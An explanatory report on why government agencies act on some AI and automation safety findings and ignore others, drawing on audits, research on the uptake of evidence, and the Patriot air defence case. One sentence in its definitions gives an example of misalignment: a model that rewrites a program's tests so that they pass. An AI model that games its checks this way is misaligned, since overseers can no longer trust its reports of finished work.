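# How governments adopt AI safety findings that conflict with institutional habits

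## What is an AI safety finding, and when does it conflict with a government habit?

An AI safety finding is a result from research, testing or an audit showing that an AI or automated system, or a safeguard around it, can fail in a way that causes harm. Government agencies receive such findings about weapons, software that helps police identify suspects, and the general-purpose AI models their own staff use. They act on some within weeks and do nothing about others for a decade, and much of that difference depends on what the agency would have to change.

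Software flaws are the easy case because fixing them was already familiar work. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for US civilian agencies, tightened those rules because new AI models could help attackers find and exploit flaws faster. Agencies now have three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, down from an average of two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). The order builds on two earlier ones (CISA, 2026), and Chris Butera, a CISA official, hoped it would not add to anyone's workload. At one agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. In late October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026)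 reported another deadline of a few days, this time for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

British police struggled more with a technically simpler change. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that their facial recognition system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They raised the threshold for a match, which reduced the bias. The following month they reversed the change after forces complained of fewer "investigative leads", as Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed. Keeping the higher threshold required no new equipment, but it gave investigators fewer of the leads they work from.

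An institutional habit is a routine, training method, career rule, doctrine or measure of success that an agency follows by default. A finding conflicts with a habit when the agency cannot act on the finding without changing the habit. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the US Army psychologist John Hawley argues that operators of automated air defence systems need more hands-on time than they get, yet the Army's ordinary personnel practices move them on before they become proficient. Slower fielding conflicts with a different habit. Hawley writes that weapons programme offices mostly watch schedule and funding, so they rarely find time to redesign or retest.

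A finding can fit a routine more or less closely, and even a close fit does not guarantee results. In 2025, organisations of all kinds fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures quoted by CyberScoop. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

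### Supervisory control and automation bias

Many findings concern the person whose job is to catch a machine's mistakes. In supervisory control, a machine acts while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. An everyday example is a car that steers itself along a motorway while the driver watches the road.

Hawley contrasts this "on-the-loop" role with "in-the-loop" control, where nothing happens until a person approves it. The Army's Patriot air defence system has both. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise every shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The two modes can look alike to the operator, but inattention causes a delay in semi-automatic mode and lets a missile launch in automatic mode.

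Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction. In a mild example of the first, Tesla's then president wrote in 2016 that he had grown so comfortable with the company's Autopilot that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The British Post Office made the second kind of error, with grave results, when it trusted a faulty accounting system over the people who ran its branches, 736 of whom were wrongly prosecuted. That system involved no AI, a reminder that automation bias can arise with any machine people trust.

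Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's reading of a mammogram, but a 1998 study of pilots found more errors of omission among the experienced ones. Automation bias can also become an institutional habit. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS, another highly automated combat system, and conclude that training, doctrine and certification can build the bias into an organisation.

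In defence, "test and evaluation" means checking whether a system works and is safe, before and after it enters service. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Misalignment is when a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. For example, a model asked to fix a program might rewrite the program's tests so that they pass.

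### Who produces findings, and how they reach an agency

Some of the findings come from universities and from government laboratories, including the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory. AI companies test their own models and publish part of what they learn, and independent testers try to make the same models fail. Auditors and regulators check whether an agency's safeguards exist and work. The most important auditor in the American cases is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and tracks whether they carry out its recommendations.

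A finding can depend on who produces it. Essex Police, in the east of England, paused its live facial recognition cameras over possible accuracy and bias risks, and three outside bodies then reported on the system: the National Physical Laboratory, the University of Cambridge and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the laboratory measured a correct identification rate of 89%. The Cambridge work reported a rate of 50.7% in an experiment with paid actors.

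Who has to answer a finding depends on how it arrives. An agency that commissions a study picks the question and sees the answer first. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had commissioned the review that found the bias in the police system, and the public learned only from the press, more than a year later, that police had known of it. Reporters cannot order an agency to do anything, but they can make it harder for the agency to stay silent. An accident inquiry has the agency's full attention but comes after the harm. Hawley warned against relying on Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, and the Army asked for his help only after Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

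Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* explains that agencies usually comment on a draft audit report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and that GAO generally prints their objections in the final version. The head of the agency then has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done, and GAO asks again at least once a year, according to *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up*. A recommendation stays open until GAO closes it as implemented or not implemented. By GAO's own count, agencies carry out about 75% of its recommendations within four years, a figure that covers every subject it audits.

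A recommendation that GAO lists as implemented may not have been carried out as first planned. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made seven recommendations on how the Pentagon managed AI. The Pentagon agreed with all seven, and GAO has closed six as implemented. One of the six was to plan how to bring users onto a shared AI development platform. The Pentagon drew up a roadmap but later abandoned the platform for alternatives, which GAO accepted. The recommendation still open is to define who is responsible for what when the Pentagon's many parts work together on AI.

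Law can bind an agency that disagrees, but it is slow. On 4 November, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office announced tougher safeguards and an independent watchdog for police facial recognition, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias. A purchasing condition can work faster because the seller wants the contract. Six days after CISA's patching order, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for US federal use, announced that matching rules would become mandatory by 7 December 2026.

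### Who can order a change

Defence ministries work through a chain of command, so a finding has to enter at the right level. GAO addresses its AI recommendations to the Secretary of Defense, who can have the deputy secretary issue guidance to the armed services. The Pentagon also has a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads AI policy and, according to the DoD Inspector General, works to "break down barriers" to AI adoption.

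The form of an order also matters. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI in a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of how projects followed them, pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that a memo is "not a department instruction". People building AI tools understood that the tenets were important, but the tenets were not rules. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained that the department had plenty of leaders but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

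A researcher is usually outside this chain. Hawley talked to the people who developed Patriot's software and training in 1992, but he didn't persuade them. Even if he had, his advice also concerned how long soldiers stay in a post, which personnel managers decide. GAO has more standing, but it has no authority to require agencies to make changes (GAO 2014). The most it can do is appeal to Congress. In October 2026 it asked lawmakers to consider directing the Pentagon to act on two earlier AI recommendations, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports.

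The White House budget office issues the main AI instructions for US civilian agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires every agency to name a Chief AI Officer and apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects when deployed. If an agency cannot adequately reduce the risks of such a system, it must stop using it. This is a strong power on paper, and a test result could trigger it.

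The safeguards have two large exceptions. First, the Chief AI Officer may waive them, though the agency must publish the waiver, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. MeriTalk notes that a White House fact sheet describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the official who can waive the safeguards also has the job of promoting AI. The second exception is AI in national security systems, which the memo leaves to separate policies, including the Pentagon's.

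In other countries, different bodies can reject an AI system. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) describes how British police forces have set their own rules for facial recognition through internal policy, without a specific statute. Anyone presenting a safety finding may therefore have to persuade one force after another. In Germany, data protection and cybersecurity units can veto a project. But Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, found that officials consult these units at set moments, such as the start of a project or the use of new data, and seldom think of oversight as continuing after approval. There may therefore be nobody expecting a finding about a system already in use. The evidence for this is thin, since the study relied on six interviews, all with people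 from a course that one of the researchers coordinated.

### Five facts for comparing cases

Agencies often welcome a finding and change nothing. Uptake here means a change in what an agency does because of a finding, as distinct from receiving or praising it. Five facts make it possible to compare one case with another:

1. The date of the finding. For an unpublished warning this is the date it reached the agency.
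2. The date of the first response, which may be only a letter of agreement. The lag runs further, from the finding's arrival to the change in practice.
3. What the agency adopted.
4. What it did not adopt. Partial adoption means acting on some recommendations, often the technical ones, and leaving others undone.
5. The trigger: the event or pressure, such as an accident, a law or press exposure, that preceded uptake.

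A government that adopts a safety measure may later withdraw it, which is called a reversal, as with the police match threshold. It may also adopt a rule on paper without changing daily practice, which is called decoupling and can be detected only by looking at the practice.

The trigger is the easiest of the five to get wrong. In March 2022 GAO recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan for completing its inventory of AI projects. The Pentagon agreed and said it would have a roadmap by the end of that year. The plan that satisfied GAO came after an October 2023 executive order led the White House budget office to ask for one. A reader who saw only the recommendation and the result would give the audit all the credit. Even a correctly identified trigger shows only what came before a change, which the agency may have already begun.

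### Why refusals are harder to document than accidents

A decision to ignore a finding may leave no record, because in most cases nobody has to write it down. A crash leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry with the power to collect documents. Hawley's unpublished 1992 paper became known because two aircraft were lost and the Army's investigators then saw how closely the paper matched what had happened.

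Agencies must put some refusals in writing. US agencies must list in their budget documents every public recommendation from GAO or an inspector general that has been open for more than a year, and justify in detail any they chose not to carry out, according to the watchdog group POGO. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that, in a review of weapons testing, the Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy would not rewrite its test policy to require continuous feedback from users, arguing that existing rules already covered this. The reporting duty applies only to auditors' recommendations, so an agency can ignore a university's finding without responding to it.

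Secrecy hides more of the record. GAO left details the Pentagon deemed sensitive out of its published 2022 AI audit, and the Pentagon's AI inventory at the time excluded classified work. Sometimes no record is kept. Britain's police inspectorate found that forces do not log how they use facial recognition on stored images, according to a summary by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. A Home Office source told PoliticsHome that the government keeps no record of the settings each force uses on its live cameras. A force could therefore loosen a safeguard in those settings without the change appearing in any central record.

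These gaps probably make researchers look more far-sighted, and agencies more stubborn, than a full count would. A warning that an agency ignored before a disaster makes a memorable case, but few people will write about a warning that was ignored without consequence or one that an engineer quietly acted on. For classified systems, the record may err in the opposite direction, since an agency could disregard sound advice for years without anyone outside knowing. Audits come closest to a full count because GAO tracks the recommendations that agencies refuse as well as those they accept. Agencies implement about three in four recommendations within four years, far more than the famous failures would suggest.

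## Why do agencies fail to act on research, and does stronger evidence help?

Since the 1960s, political scientists and sociologists have proposed that agencies ignore research for reasons other than not knowing about it or not believing it. Most of their theories treat the quality of the research as a minor factor. If these theories are right, clearer reports and better studies would solve only part of the problem. The evidence for them came mainly from historical cases, such as a crisis, a weapon, and a few armies between the world wars. More recently, economists have tracked what officials did with dozens of research results, and their data support some of the older theories better than others.

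### Routines, appearances and frames

Soviet crews who built missile sites in Cuba in 1962 laid them out much as they did at home and at first barely camouflaged them, even though their government was trying to keep the sites secret. This helped American analysts recognise the sites from the air. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), the political scientist Graham Allison attributed the crews' behaviour to standard operating procedures, the fixed ways an organisation carries out a recurring task.

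Allison's rule of thumb was that what an organisation does today is the best predictor of what it will do tomorrow. He expected large changes mainly after disasters or big budget swings. This implies that an agency would readily adopt a finding that only alters a step in an existing procedure, but not one that needs a new procedure, however convincing the research.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many rules and offices that seem to have little to do with their daily work because these make them look legitimate. A school needs the trust of parents and governments, so it adopts the structure people expect a school to have. Where that structure would get in the way of teaching, the staff keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They expected organisations that do this to avoid close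 inspection. An agency that works this way would respond to an embarrassing finding quickly, with a new policy or committee. Stronger evidence would increase the pressure to respond, but the response might still exist only on paper.

Carol Weiss, who studied how officials use social science, pointed out in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) that people mean at least seven things by "using" research. Researchers usually mean problem-solving, in which a study supplies a fact that an official needs to make a decision. Weiss thought this happened rarely. Officials also cite research to support a position they already hold, or commission a study to delay a decision. She thought the most common use was "enlightenment", in which ideas from many studies gradually change how officials think about a problem, often without anyone being able to name a study. If she was right, checking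 whether an agency acted on a particular study will understate the influence of research as a whole.

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden tried to explain why US nuclear war planners calculated damage from blast for decades but left out damage from fire. She attributed the omission to an "organisational frame", a shared sense of what counts as a problem and what a solution must look like. An organisation spends its research money on problems inside its frame, so it gets better at solving them. Even if nobody suppresses information, it learns little about other problems and then treats its own ignorance as a sign that they are too uncertain to plan for.

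Allison's account implies that an agency should find small changes easy, but Eden's implies that even a small change will fail if the finding concerns something the agency does not measure. More evidence of the same kind will not help until someone turns it into a method that the agency's own staff can use.

### What makes armed forces change

Barry Posen compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). He argued that armed forces seldom change their doctrine unprompted, because a new doctrine upsets the routines and careers of the people in charge. They change it after a defeat, or when civilian leaders step in because they fear a war. Civilians lack military expertise, so they rely on dissenting officers, whom Posen called mavericks. In his best example, the Royal Air Force preferred bombers, but in the late 1930s ministers pushed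 it towards the fighters it needed in the Battle of Britain.

Stephen Rosen read the same history differently, arguing in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that air force officers had worked on air defence long before ministers intervened, and that the ministers only sped things up. He also doubted that mavericks achieve much, since their colleagues distrust them. In his view, peacetime change needs respected senior officers who have a new idea of how to win and open a route to promotion for the younger officers who practise it. US Navy pilots could rise to command aircraft carriers, so ambitious young officers could specialise in flying without hurting their chances of promotion. This kind of change is slow because the younger officers have to rise through the ranks first.

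If Posen is right, a researcher with a safety finding should take it to ministers or legislators. If Rosen is right, the researcher needs the support of a general who controls postings, and should expect to wait many years. But both men were explaining how militaries adopt new ways of fighting. A finding that operators need more training, or that a weapon should enter service later, offers no new way to win, so it may lack the sponsors Rosen describes even when officers accept that it is correct.

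To measure how often agencies ignore research, someone has to start with a full list of findings and check what happened to each, because famous cases like these cannot show the frequency.

### What 30 cities did with their own results

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. This "nudge unit" helps governments test nudges, which are small changes in wording or design that prompt the public to do something without forcing or paying them. In one trial, a city sent some people with overdue traffic fines the usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared how many in each group paid within three months.

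Conditions favoured adoption because the changes were cheap, city staff helped to design them, and lawyers and communications teams had dealt with most objections before each trial began. On average, the nudges raised the outcome the city cared about by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%. Staff had not forgotten the results either. In 14 of the 15 cases where contacts said they remembered them, they were right.

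Starting in March 2021, the economists spent a year asking every department what it now sent out. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used any tested version since the trial. Cities had adopted 20 of the 73 nudges, or 27%.

| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| All 73 trials | 27% |
| Zero or negative effect (16 trials) | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant (24) | 25% |
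| Positive and statistically significant effect (33) | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Middle third | 28% |
| Largest third | 38% |
| Smaller cities | 22% |
| Larger cities | 32% |
| City without a "data-driven" certificate | 24% |
| City with the certificate | 30% |
| Original city contact had left | 19% |
| Original city contact still there | 33% |
| New communication (52) | 12% |
| Existing communication (21) | 67% |

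Cities were almost as likely to adopt a nudge that had failed as one that had clearly worked. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, but with so few trials the rise could be chance. Experts had expected trial results to matter much more. In a brief with the same title, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that 118 forecasters, mostly researchers and nudge-unit staff, predicted that cities would adopt 11% of nudges with no benefit and 47% of those with a significant benefit.

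The largest difference by far was between old and new communications. Cities usually kept the change when a trial had reworded a letter they already sent, but they usually stopped sending letters they had introduced for the trial. The gap was 55 percentage points. Forecasters had expected 11, and the government workers among them had expected 22. Cities even dropped two new communications that had improved the outcome by more than 20 points.

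The pattern probably fits Allison's account. The certificates give weaker support to Meyer and Rowan's. An outside programme awards them to cities it judges to be well managed and "data-driven". Certified cities adopted nudges only slightly more often than the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Certification is a poor guide to what a city does with its own data, although the cities may have earned it for good work elsewhere.

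Some evidence also supports Weiss. DellaVigna and colleagues also recorded broader adoption, such as when a department dropped its text reminders about court hearings but began sending similar ones about citations. They found this in 22% of trials. It had no clear link to whether the original communication was old or new, but it was about 26 percentage points more likely when the result was statistically significant, after allowing for other differences. Strong evidence may therefore have influenced how officials thought even where they dropped the tested communication. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they had to rely on what city staff chose to mention.

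### Telling inertia apart from cost

The cost of materials and postage cannot explain much of the gap in adoption between existing and new communications. A city might stop sending a new letter to save postage, since the letter needs new money every year while an existing one is already in the budget. But when DellaVigna and colleagues looked separately at emails, texts and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, they found nearly the same gap as for paper.

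Better management in departments that already send letters does not seem to explain the gap. When the economists compared trials within the same city, using ten cities that had tested both old and new communications, the gap remained, at 59 points. A good city can still have a weak department, so they also measured how many forms each department put online and how often it updated them. On both measures, the departments in the study closely resembled the same departments in similar cities nearby. Departments with existing letters posted more forms, but so did their counterparts in the comparison cities.

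Hidden differences, such as officials liking some nudges better from the start, are harder to rule out. But a new communication takes more work to set up, so the officials who agreed to one were probably keener than average, which should have raised adoption. When the economists controlled for policy area, staff seniority and other features, the gap widened slightly to 60 points.

The remaining explanation was inertia, which they describe as a decision in two steps. The total effort of adoption is C = C1 + C2, where C1 is the organisational effort of sending anything at all and C2 is the effort of choosing the words. C1 is close to zero for an existing letter, because somebody already has the job of sending it, but high for a new letter, which nobody has the job of sending once the trial ends.

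If this is right, cities should fail to send communications rather than choose the wrong version, and the results fit that prediction. When cities failed to adopt a new communication, they always stopped sending it altogether rather than going back to the old wording. When a trial had tested several versions and the city adopted one, it picked the most effective in five cases out of six.

Strong evidence also increased adoption, but only when cities were already sending the communication that the nudge would change. Among these existing communications, cities adopted 45% of the nudges without a significant benefit (about five of 11) and 90% of those with one (about nine of ten). Among new communications, the published totals imply that cities adopted only one of the 23 nudges with a significant benefit. However, the 90% figure is based on just ten trials, and adoption followed statistical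 significance more closely than the size of the effect.

The analysis distinguishes inertia from the cost of postage better than from the staff work involved. An email is free to send, but someone must still compile the list of recipients and answer the replies. DellaVigna and colleagues treat this work as part of inertia, which they call an "umbrella term". To narrow it down, they asked city staff what would have helped them most. They got answers for 25 of the 31 trials in which a nudge had worked but the city had not adopted it, and from 45 officials in other cities. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, ahead of staff, money and technical help. Stronger evidence and simple reminders came last. One official explained that even employees who value evaluation neglect it "if it's not part of what their manager expects them to do".

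The economists also estimated how much weight officials gave to their own trials. In their model an official starts with a belief about how well a nudge works and then averages it with the trial result. The weight on the result is

weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + sampling variance)

where the prior variance measures how unsure the official was beforehand and the sampling variance measures how noisy the trial was. Adoption patterns in the 73 trials imply a starting belief of 0.40 percentage points and a prior variance of about 0.05. The median trial had a sampling variance of 0.35, so its result gets a weight of about 0.13. If such a trial found a gain of 5 points, the official's estimate would rise from 0.40 to only about 1.0. The economists inferred these beliefs from what cities did and never asked about them directly. A version in which officials ignored the results completely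 fits the data even better.

If cities had adopted every nudge that showed a benefit, the average outcome would have improved by 2.70 percentage points. The actual improvement was 0.89 points, about a third of that. New communications account for nearly all of the shortfall.

### Do officials believe research when they see it?

Officials may believe a result even if they give it little weight in practice. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) measured belief and action separately in Brazil, where elected mayors have wide control over local policy.

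Their experiment on beliefs involved 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors. The officials guessed how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills. To learn what a real study had found, they could then bid tickets from a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they bid the equivalent of about $36. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the study was large, though apparently less than the statistics would justify. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

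In the experiment on action, the researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818 at a national convention, to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters. The presenter described trials in which such letters had led more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent reminders. About 32% of municipalities in the control group did, and attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the share by about four points on average.

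This is the best evidence that telling leaders about research can change what a government does. But the policy was easy to accept. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and the mayors who came left with a printed brief and a template for the letter. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the session was far more persuasive in cities that already sent a letter (42%) than elsewhere (3%). That would match their own result, but the estimate is imprecise and another model fits the data about as well.

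Safety research consists mostly of bad news, so it matters a good deal whether officials give bad news less weight than good, and the evidence on this is mixed. In belief experiments with about 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that participants responded more to good news about a programme than to bad (*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, 2023). Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among the Brazilian officials and did not find it. Both teams found signs that officials pay too little attention to how precise a study is.

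Officials also care where advice and evidence come from. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between hypothetical programmes meant to raise school enrolment. Participants would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, a difference larger than the whole effect of most real programmes. They would accept an effect 6.4 points smaller if the programme was backed by a formal evaluation from the same country. Military or police officials may likewise discount a failure found in another country's system, although these experiments did not test that.

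Studies of actual government decisions are less encouraging than the laboratory evidence. Rao (2024) matched 128 evaluations of cash transfer programmes in Latin America and the Caribbean to later spending on the same programmes. Governments did not raise spending more when results were larger, more surprising or more positive. In *Research Information and the Last-Mile*, Agte, Morales and colleagues ran a field experiment while the Dominican Republic was extending an education programme nationwide. Sharing the research with officials did not improve adoption, but extra follow-up calls did.

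The Brazilian result is compatible with these failures. Mayors had direct authority over the letters and were given both a reason to act and the means to do so. A spending ministry that reads an evaluation of a large programme usually has neither direct authority over the programme nor the means to act, and many other people have a say in its budget.

### Rank and credibility at the World Bank

Research about AI has to spread within an organisation before anyone there can act on it. *How Do Organizations Learn?* (Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma, 2026) tracks one piece of evidence on generative AI through the World Bank and examines what helped it spread.

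*Evidence Transmission* described the design in advance. The sample covered 511 divisions at the bank's headquarters, and the researchers planned to pick one employee at random in each. In three-quarters of the divisions, this person would learn about a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on how ChatGPT affects workers' productivity. Some of these employees were senior and some junior. Half of them would also hear that Noy and Zhang worked at MIT, that the journal *Science* had published the study and that a similar experiment agreed with it. The researchers would also show the employees either a group of colleagues in which 75% had used ChatGPT for work or one in which 20% had. About a week later, they would survey the rest of each division to see what information had reached them.

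Evidence spread significantly further when a senior person received it. Colleagues recalled more details of the study, and its materials attracted more attention. Neither stronger credentials nor what people heard about their colleagues' use of ChatGPT made a detectable difference. The ChatGPT result resembles one from *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence*, Guedes-Neto's field experiment in Peru, India and Tanzania. Officials were less interested in a demonstration of research when they learned that others in their ministry had already accepted it, perhaps because they assumed the ministry now had the knowledge it needed.

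The World Bank study mainly measured awareness and recall, which fall well short of uptake. Many employees could also use the finding they passed on for their own benefit. Senior staff might be less eager to circulate a study showing that a tool they had approved was unsafe. Still, the effect of rank fits what city officials said about priorities, and it suggests that a researcher who briefs only technical staff will often reach nobody else. Posen and Rosen both expect senior people to matter but disagree about which ones, so the effect does not favour one over the other.

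### From letters to safety findings

Nobody in the city trials had much reason to object, because the cities had volunteered for the research and the nudges served goals their departments already had, such as collecting fines or recruiting police officers. Even so, the cities did not adopt the nudge after almost three-quarters of the trials. An AI safety finding that requires a new procedure faces the same inertia and often opposition as well.

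The 12% adoption rate for new communications is still a poor forecast for safety findings. Leaders rarely see a reminder about water bills but may see a warning about a weapon, and city staff said they most lacked priority from leaders. Follow-up differs too. Agencies carry out about three in four of GAO's recommendations, perhaps partly because GAO keeps asking about them, much like the calls Dominican officials received. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the cities had not committed to adopting anything and some GAO recommendations require little more than a plan.

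The 67% adoption rate for existing communications probably overstates the prospects for safety findings. British police chiefs only had to change an existing setting to raise their facial recognition threshold, yet they reversed the change after it left investigators with fewer leads. No city in the nudge trials had to give up something it valued to adopt a revised letter. When acting on a finding lowers a number the agency judges itself by, an easily amended routine may lead to quick adoption but not lasting adoption.

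Safety evidence is also harder to weigh. A city can compare payment rates among thousands of letters within a few months, but dangerous failures of an automated system may be rare. Two accidents in ten years give a very noisy estimate of the accident rate, and the formula above rightly gives noisy results little weight. An official who is slow to change their mind after two accidents is not necessarily stubborn. But the decision should also depend on how bad an accident would be. If a failure kills people, even a small change in the estimated risk can justify an expensive precaution. The city letters don't show how well officials take severity into account.

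Better evidence is most likely to help where an agency already bases a decision on test results, such as whether to grant a certification that a system needs before entering service. Where an agency has no such decision process, researchers may gain more from getting one established than from repeating the experiment. This is an inference from 21 trials of city communications, and there is little data to test it more widely. VoxDev, which publishes summaries of development research, notes that even for ordinary policy there are no good data on which evidence officials consult or when.

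Explanations based on frames and careers are harder to test with this kind of study. City departments already counted payments and applications, so the trials produced results in terms that officials understood and didn't test Eden's theory. The wording of a letter also didn't affect anyone's promotion. Testing Posen's and Rosen's theories requires cases where acting on a finding would have changed how long soldiers train and which posts they hold.

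## What did the US Army do with research on Patriot's automatic mode?

The Patriot air defence system is a suitable case for testing Posen's and Rosen's theories. Researchers warned the Army about the system's automatic mode in the early 1980s, in 1992 and in 2004. The Army followed the earliest advice until the 1991 Gulf War, did not act on the 1992 paper until its crews had shot down two allied aircraft, and carried out some of the 2004 report's recommendations.

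| | Early design studies | Hawley's paper | Army Research Laboratory report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of finding | Late 1970s to January 1984 | 1992 | October 2004 |
| First response | Guidance to units by January 1984 | Developers unpersuaded in 1992 | Request for more detailed reports by 2005 |
| Adopted | A rule against using automatic mode, reversed in 1991 | Nothing before 2004 | A setting that requires an operator's consent, more checks before firing, supplementary trainers |
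| Not adopted | Nothing on record | Caution about automatic mode | Deliberate-practice training, much longer training, longer postings |
| Trigger | Patriot's entry into service | The 2003 shootdowns | The 2003 shootdowns |

### How the two modes work

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of missile launchers and a van from which a small crew fights the air battle. As Hawley lays it out, an engagement has five steps:

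1. The radar picks up an object, and the computer classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else.
2. The crew compares that label with whatever else they know about the sky around them.
3. They judge whether the object is hostile and whether their rules allow them to fire.
4. The computer picks out targets that meet preset criteria. It then waits for an operator's approval in semi-automatic mode, or fires unless stopped in automatic mode.
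5. After launch, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

The crew can in principle deliberate in both modes, but in automatic mode they have only the time before launch, which may be a few seconds. They also have few ways to influence the process once it starts. Hawley describes the mode as mostly all-or-none, so a crew cannot easily keep the computer's speed while holding back one doubtful shot.

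An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's control logic from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against long-range missiles. The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone authorised it, the computer ran most of the battle. That made sense for a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated almost any error. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and objects are harder to tell apart, and misidentifying an aircraft can kill a friendly crew. The mode stayed in Patriot, in Hawley's account, because it was already available and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

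### A rule against automatic mode, and its reversal

During Patriot's development, some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to use it. Hawley worked on a series of studies that suggested it should not be, at least for defence against aircraft. The control logic was "brittle", meaning it handled clear-cut cases well but was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous ones. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode.

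The Army therefore adopted this finding without an accident to prompt it. The finding was also easy to adopt, because semi-automatic mode closely resembled the way crews had operated Hawk, Patriot's predecessor.

The rule lasted until 1991, Hawley recalled in *Controlling armed robots*, a 2011 letter in Armed Forces Journal. From 1988 the Army had upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. When Iraq fired Scud missiles during the Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley accepts that missile defence needs this much automation, but he objects to the Army's conclusion from the war that crews could trust the mode in general.

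The Army's evidence for that trust was weak. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then reduced the figure to 79% of those fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. Slate attributes a figure of 9% to a GAO report and one of 2% to the Israeli military. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues were still reviewing the dispute in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999). But even a perfect record against Scuds would not have shown that Patriot could tell a Scud from a friendly aircraft. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft during the war, which were more relevant to the danger of hitting one than the Scud hit rate was.

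Hawley wrote his 1992 paper during a project on automated command at Fort Bliss, Texas, then the home of Army air defence. When the project ended late that year, he moved on to other work, and nobody was required to respond to the paper.

It is hard for people outside the Army to judge how precisely the original version foresaw the shootdowns. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a later version, warns that people who supervise a machine lose track of the situation and lose their skills, but it also cites research from after 1992 and discusses the 2003 war. The main evidence that the original foresaw the shootdowns is Hawley's account that a member of the Army's investigating team told him it had predicted everything.

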